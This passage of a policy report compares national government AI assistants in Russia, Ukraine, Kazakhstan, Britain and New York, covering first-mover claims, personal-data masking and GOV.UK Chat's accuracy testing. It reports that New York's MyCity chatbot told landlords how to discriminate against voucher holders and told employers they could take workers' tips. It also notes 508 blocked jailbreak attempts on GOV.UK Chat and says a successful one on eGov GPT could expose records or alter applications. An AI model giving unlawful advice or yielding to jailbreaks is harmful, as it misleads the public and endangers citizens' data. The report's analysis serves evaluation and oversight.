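Russia's plan looks similar to Kazakhstan's. On 30 September 2026 the deputy digital minister, Sergei Tsvetkov, listed the ministry's tasks for the year, which included providing the 50 most popular services through dialogue. Robot Max was also to learn more than 500 new topics and appear on 1,200 websites of federal and regional agencies, according to Samusenko's *На "Госуслугах" появятся ИИ-помощники и агенты* (2026). The article does not state how many services already work this way. There is no sign that either country took the number 50 from the other, and it is a natural round number for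 a first batch.

The Russian ministry's second, larger project is a national AI assistant on Gosuslugi. In June the ministry's head, Maksut Shadaev, said that developers were building a prototype, according to Interfax's *В России создадут национальный ИИ-ассистент на базе "Госуслуг"* (2026). In late November he was still saying that the portal "could" become the national agent, as Kommersant's *Шадаев допустил преобразование «Госуслуг» в национального ИИ-агента* (2026) reported. One reason he gave was that the state already knows a lot about each user. That information helps an assistant fill in forms, but citizens could equally see the state's knowledge of them as a reason for caution.

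Britain has deliberately not gone this far. GOV.UK Chat finds and explains published guidance but does not attempt to give advice, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the chat. GDS wrote about moving "from answers to actions" in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), and has since run a separate pilot of an AI agent that helps people aged 16 to 24 explore careers. The next planned upgrade to the chat, due in March 2027, is called "agentic answers", but GDS's *GOV.UK app* mainly describes faster and more complete answers.

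### Who was first

Ukrainian officials call Diia.AI the world's first national AI agent to deliver public services, but the claim has changed over time. In September 2025, Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine launches state AI on Google Gemini* (2025) reported that Ukraine was the first country to introduce a national assistant based on Gemini. This is a much narrower claim, because other governments could already have had assistants based on other models. By May 2026, the Ukrainian ministry said that Ukraine "remains the first country" whose assistant provides finished services in the chat.

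| Date | Assistant | What it could deliver |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Voice bot of Kazakhstan's state contact center | 10 services |
| September 2025 | Diia.AI on the portal | Income certificates |
| April 2026 | eGov GPT | Applications for services, 50 of them by August |
| May 2026 | Diia.AI in the app | Residence certificates, notices of fines with a payment link |

Ukraine launched its chat assistant, Diia.AI, about seven months before Kazakhstan launched eGov GPT. By the time Diia.AI became available on phones, eGov GPT had been open for weeks, so Ukraine was no longer the only country offering this kind of service.

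Kazakhstan's voice bot also complicates the claim, because it was already providing services at least five months before Diia.AI opened. It counts only if a telephone robot that covers ten services is a "national AI agent". If ten services are too few, then Diia.AI's single service, issuing an income certificate, is not enough either. The better argument for Ukraine is that Diia.AI's language model could interpret free text, which the phone bot may not have done.

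The OECD's listing of *Diia.AI* (2026) repeats the words "world's first", but Ukraine's contact point submitted the entry, so it does not independently confirm the claim. Testing the claim properly would require checking many more countries.

Shadaev also said in June that Russia was the first country to gather all its services in one place, and that the same applied to the AI assistant. The first claim concerns the portal. The assistant is a prototype that the public cannot use, so it does not count as a first.

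### Foreign models and personal data

Diia.AI depends on Gemini, a model that Ukraine does not control. It runs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses and governments, so Google could withdraw it or change its terms. A downloaded copy of AlemLLM does not carry this risk. Ukraine is developing its own model, Siaivo, with the telecoms company Kyivstar, and EconoTimes has reported a version with 26 billion parameters.

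Diia.AI masks personal data before a request reaches the cloud model. Kyslyi does not give the details, but systems of this kind usually replace a name or number with a placeholder before the model processes the text, then put the real value back afterwards. A request for "a certificate for Olena Kovalenko" might reach the model as "a certificate for PERSON_1", which still lets the model recognise the service.

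Masking works much better on names and numbers than on descriptions of a person's situation. If a user writes that she is divorcing the only surgeon in her village, the sentence contains no name or number to mask, but anyone in the village could identify the couple. Kyslyi writes that the agent must be "100% safe", and masking alone cannot guarantee that for free text.

Britain's GOV.UK Chat uses a cruder filter, which rejects any question containing patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers or card numbers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the filter in an official record of October 2025, which covered the version then in testing. eGov GPT could not use this filter because people have to supply personal details to apply for anything.

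*GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's October 2025 privacy notice for the test version, states that the Claude model ran on Amazon's cloud in accounts that GDS controls. Amazon processed the data in the EU, and Anthropic had no access to it. GDS kept conversations on its servers for 12 months, even if users cleared the history on their phones. Under the rule Konyashkin described, Kazakh government employees could not use such a system, because its servers are outside Kazakhstan.

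When a reader asked why GDS had not hosted an open model itself, its lead product manager, Sam Dub, replied that the team had tested several models and chosen the one with the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. GDS accepted some dependence on foreign companies in return for better answers. With AlemLLM, Kazakhstan has leaned towards less dependence, but it has published nothing that would show whether this makes answers less accurate, or by how much.

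The British record lists the exact model version, cloud region and storage period. With a similar page for eGov GPT, users could answer several questions that they currently cannot.

### How Britain tested its assistant

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) began work on a prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, and nearly 70% of that year's testers found it useful. Those results are now old, and GDS has since changed the model supplier and rebuilt much of the system. It then ran two public pilots, on the web from 2024 and in the GOV.UK app in 2025. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results.

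| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 questions within its scope |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Closer observation | 99 timed usability tests, 15 diaries | 12 observed users |

Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Experts and automated tools scored the answers together, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many answers scored as inaccurate dealt correctly with part of a question but missed the rest.

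The assistant also declines some questions. It answered 88% of those within its scope. If the 90% describes only the questions it answered, the share that received an accurate answer was

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

so about one suitable question in five got an inaccurate answer or none. GDS does not combine the figures in this way, and the two may come from different samples. Still, a government that published only the 90% would give too rosy a picture, and one that published only the answer rate could raise it by letting the assistant guess.

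The satisfaction figures are much less certain than the accuracy score. GDS reports that 73% of app users surveyed found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 people who answered the app survey. If the figures come from those responses, the margin of error is about 13 or 14 percentage points either way. That margin does not account for the possibility that people who volunteer to test an app are unusually keen on it.

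Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. In a separate study, 144 people tried answers at four speeds and were more satisfied with faster ones. GDS would like to show each answer as the model generates it, but this would mean redesigning the safety checks, some of which examine the finished text.

GOV.UK Chat opened to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported that the assistant was performing at the same level as in the recent pilot. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described it as experimental. GDS spent nearly three years on the assistant, which does less than eGov GPT is supposed to do.

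### What the British results mean for eGov GPT

The 90% figure doesn't apply to eGov GPT because it comes from a different model answering questions about British guidance. The standard for success also differs. A partial answer about childcare is still of some use to a parent, but an application with one part wrong may be refused.

GOV.UK Chat links every answer to its source, so users who doubt an answer can check it against the original page. eGov GPT users have no official page they can use to check whether the assistant chose the service they had in mind.

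Some of the practical findings from GOV.UK Chat should apply well to eGov GPT. In the web pilot, GDS noticed that people phrased questions ambiguously and sometimes got no answer, so it made the assistant ask for clarification. This matters even more for an assistant that prepares applications. GDS also found that some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which GOV.UK Chat cannot yet offer. eGov GPT's terminals have consultants nearby, but someone using the phone app at home may want the same help and have nobody to ask.

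GOV.UK Chat's evaluation method would also work for eGov GPT. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including whether an answer sticks to its sources, whether it leaves out necessary details and whether the assistant answers consistently. The ministry would have to add criteria for the choice of service, the values in the form and the outcome at the agency.

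GOV.UK Chat's security results are the most misleading to apply to eGov GPT. During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the assistant, or trick it into a harmful or inappropriate reply, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. That count excludes any attempts that went unnoticed. More importantly, GOV.UK Chat has no access to the personal data people give to government services, so a successful jailbreak would mostly produce embarrassing text, whereas one on eGov GPT might expose somebody's records or alter an application.

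### Wrong legal advice in New York

New York launched the MyCity chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform in 2023 to answer questions from businesses. In 2024 journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it told people to break the law. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers and told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

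The journalists found examples of wrong answers but did not measure how often the chatbot was wrong. Still, a single wrong answer could lead a landlord to break the law by turning away voucher holders. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the city left the chatbot online. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had told a panel that government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

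New York City's chatbot ended only after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office on 1 January 2026. That month, he called it "functionally unusable" and a waste of about half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and no date had been set for taking it down. VICE has since reported it as discontinued. Mamdani was blaming his predecessor for a $12 billion budget gap at the time, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), so his verdict is weaker evidence of the chatbot's quality than the tests were.

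The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed MyCity poorly after spending $100 million on the entire system, of which the chatbot was a tiny part. The finding concerns projects and contracts, not the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

eGov GPT has some protection that MyCity lacked. When it prepares an application, a form limits what it can enter and an agency examines the result. The New York landlord could act on a false answer at once, with no official in between. But this protection disappears when an eGov GPT user only asks a question. If a tenant asks whether the owner of a flat may refuse to let her register there, and the assistant gets the law wrong, no form will catch the mistake. The ministry therefore needs to test legal answers as well as applications.

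In New York, testers independent of the operator found the chatbot's errors by asking ordinary questions, which supports Ahn's case for a public test of eGov GPT. Publishing the errors did not by itself get the chatbot withdrawn, so it would help to agree beforehand on what result would make the ministry suspend a service.

### Kazakhstan's exports of eGov modules

Since December 2023, Kazakhstan has signed agreements to transfer eGov modules to Tajikistan, Sierra Leone and Togo, according to Ahn. The modules include Smart Bridge, which connects databases, and the analytics system Smart Data Ukimet. KazAID, the Kazakh development aid agency, supports the transfers with grants, so the recipients don't pay Kazakhstan for the modules. A signed agreement does not prove that a module is in use.

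In September 2026 the ITU added specifications for an analytics component based on Smart Data Ukimet to its global repository, where other governments can consult them. In June Sangbu Kim, the World Bank vice president responsible for digital technology and AI, told The Astana Times that Kazakhstan had a good chance of selling its digital services and AI products abroad. Kim was speaking in general terms, and Ahn, who reported the remark, suggested eGov GPT as the next candidate. None of the sources cited here reports an agreement to export it or talks about one.

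eGov GPT would be harder to move to another country than Smart Bridge. Software that passes records between databases works much the same way everywhere, but an assistant has to be built around a country's services, forms, eligibility rules and languages. Tajikistan would need it in Tajik, and Togo in French. In a country without linked databases, the assistant could explain services but would have few records to fill in forms with. Such a country might have to adopt the modules that Kazakhstan is already giving away before it adopts the assistant.

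The recipient would also have to decide where to run the assistant. AlemLLM needs several powerful processors, which a small government may not own. Running the assistant in Kazakhstan would be cheaper, but Togolese citizens would then send their family and health details to a foreign state's servers, an arrangement Kazakhstan forbids for its own officials.
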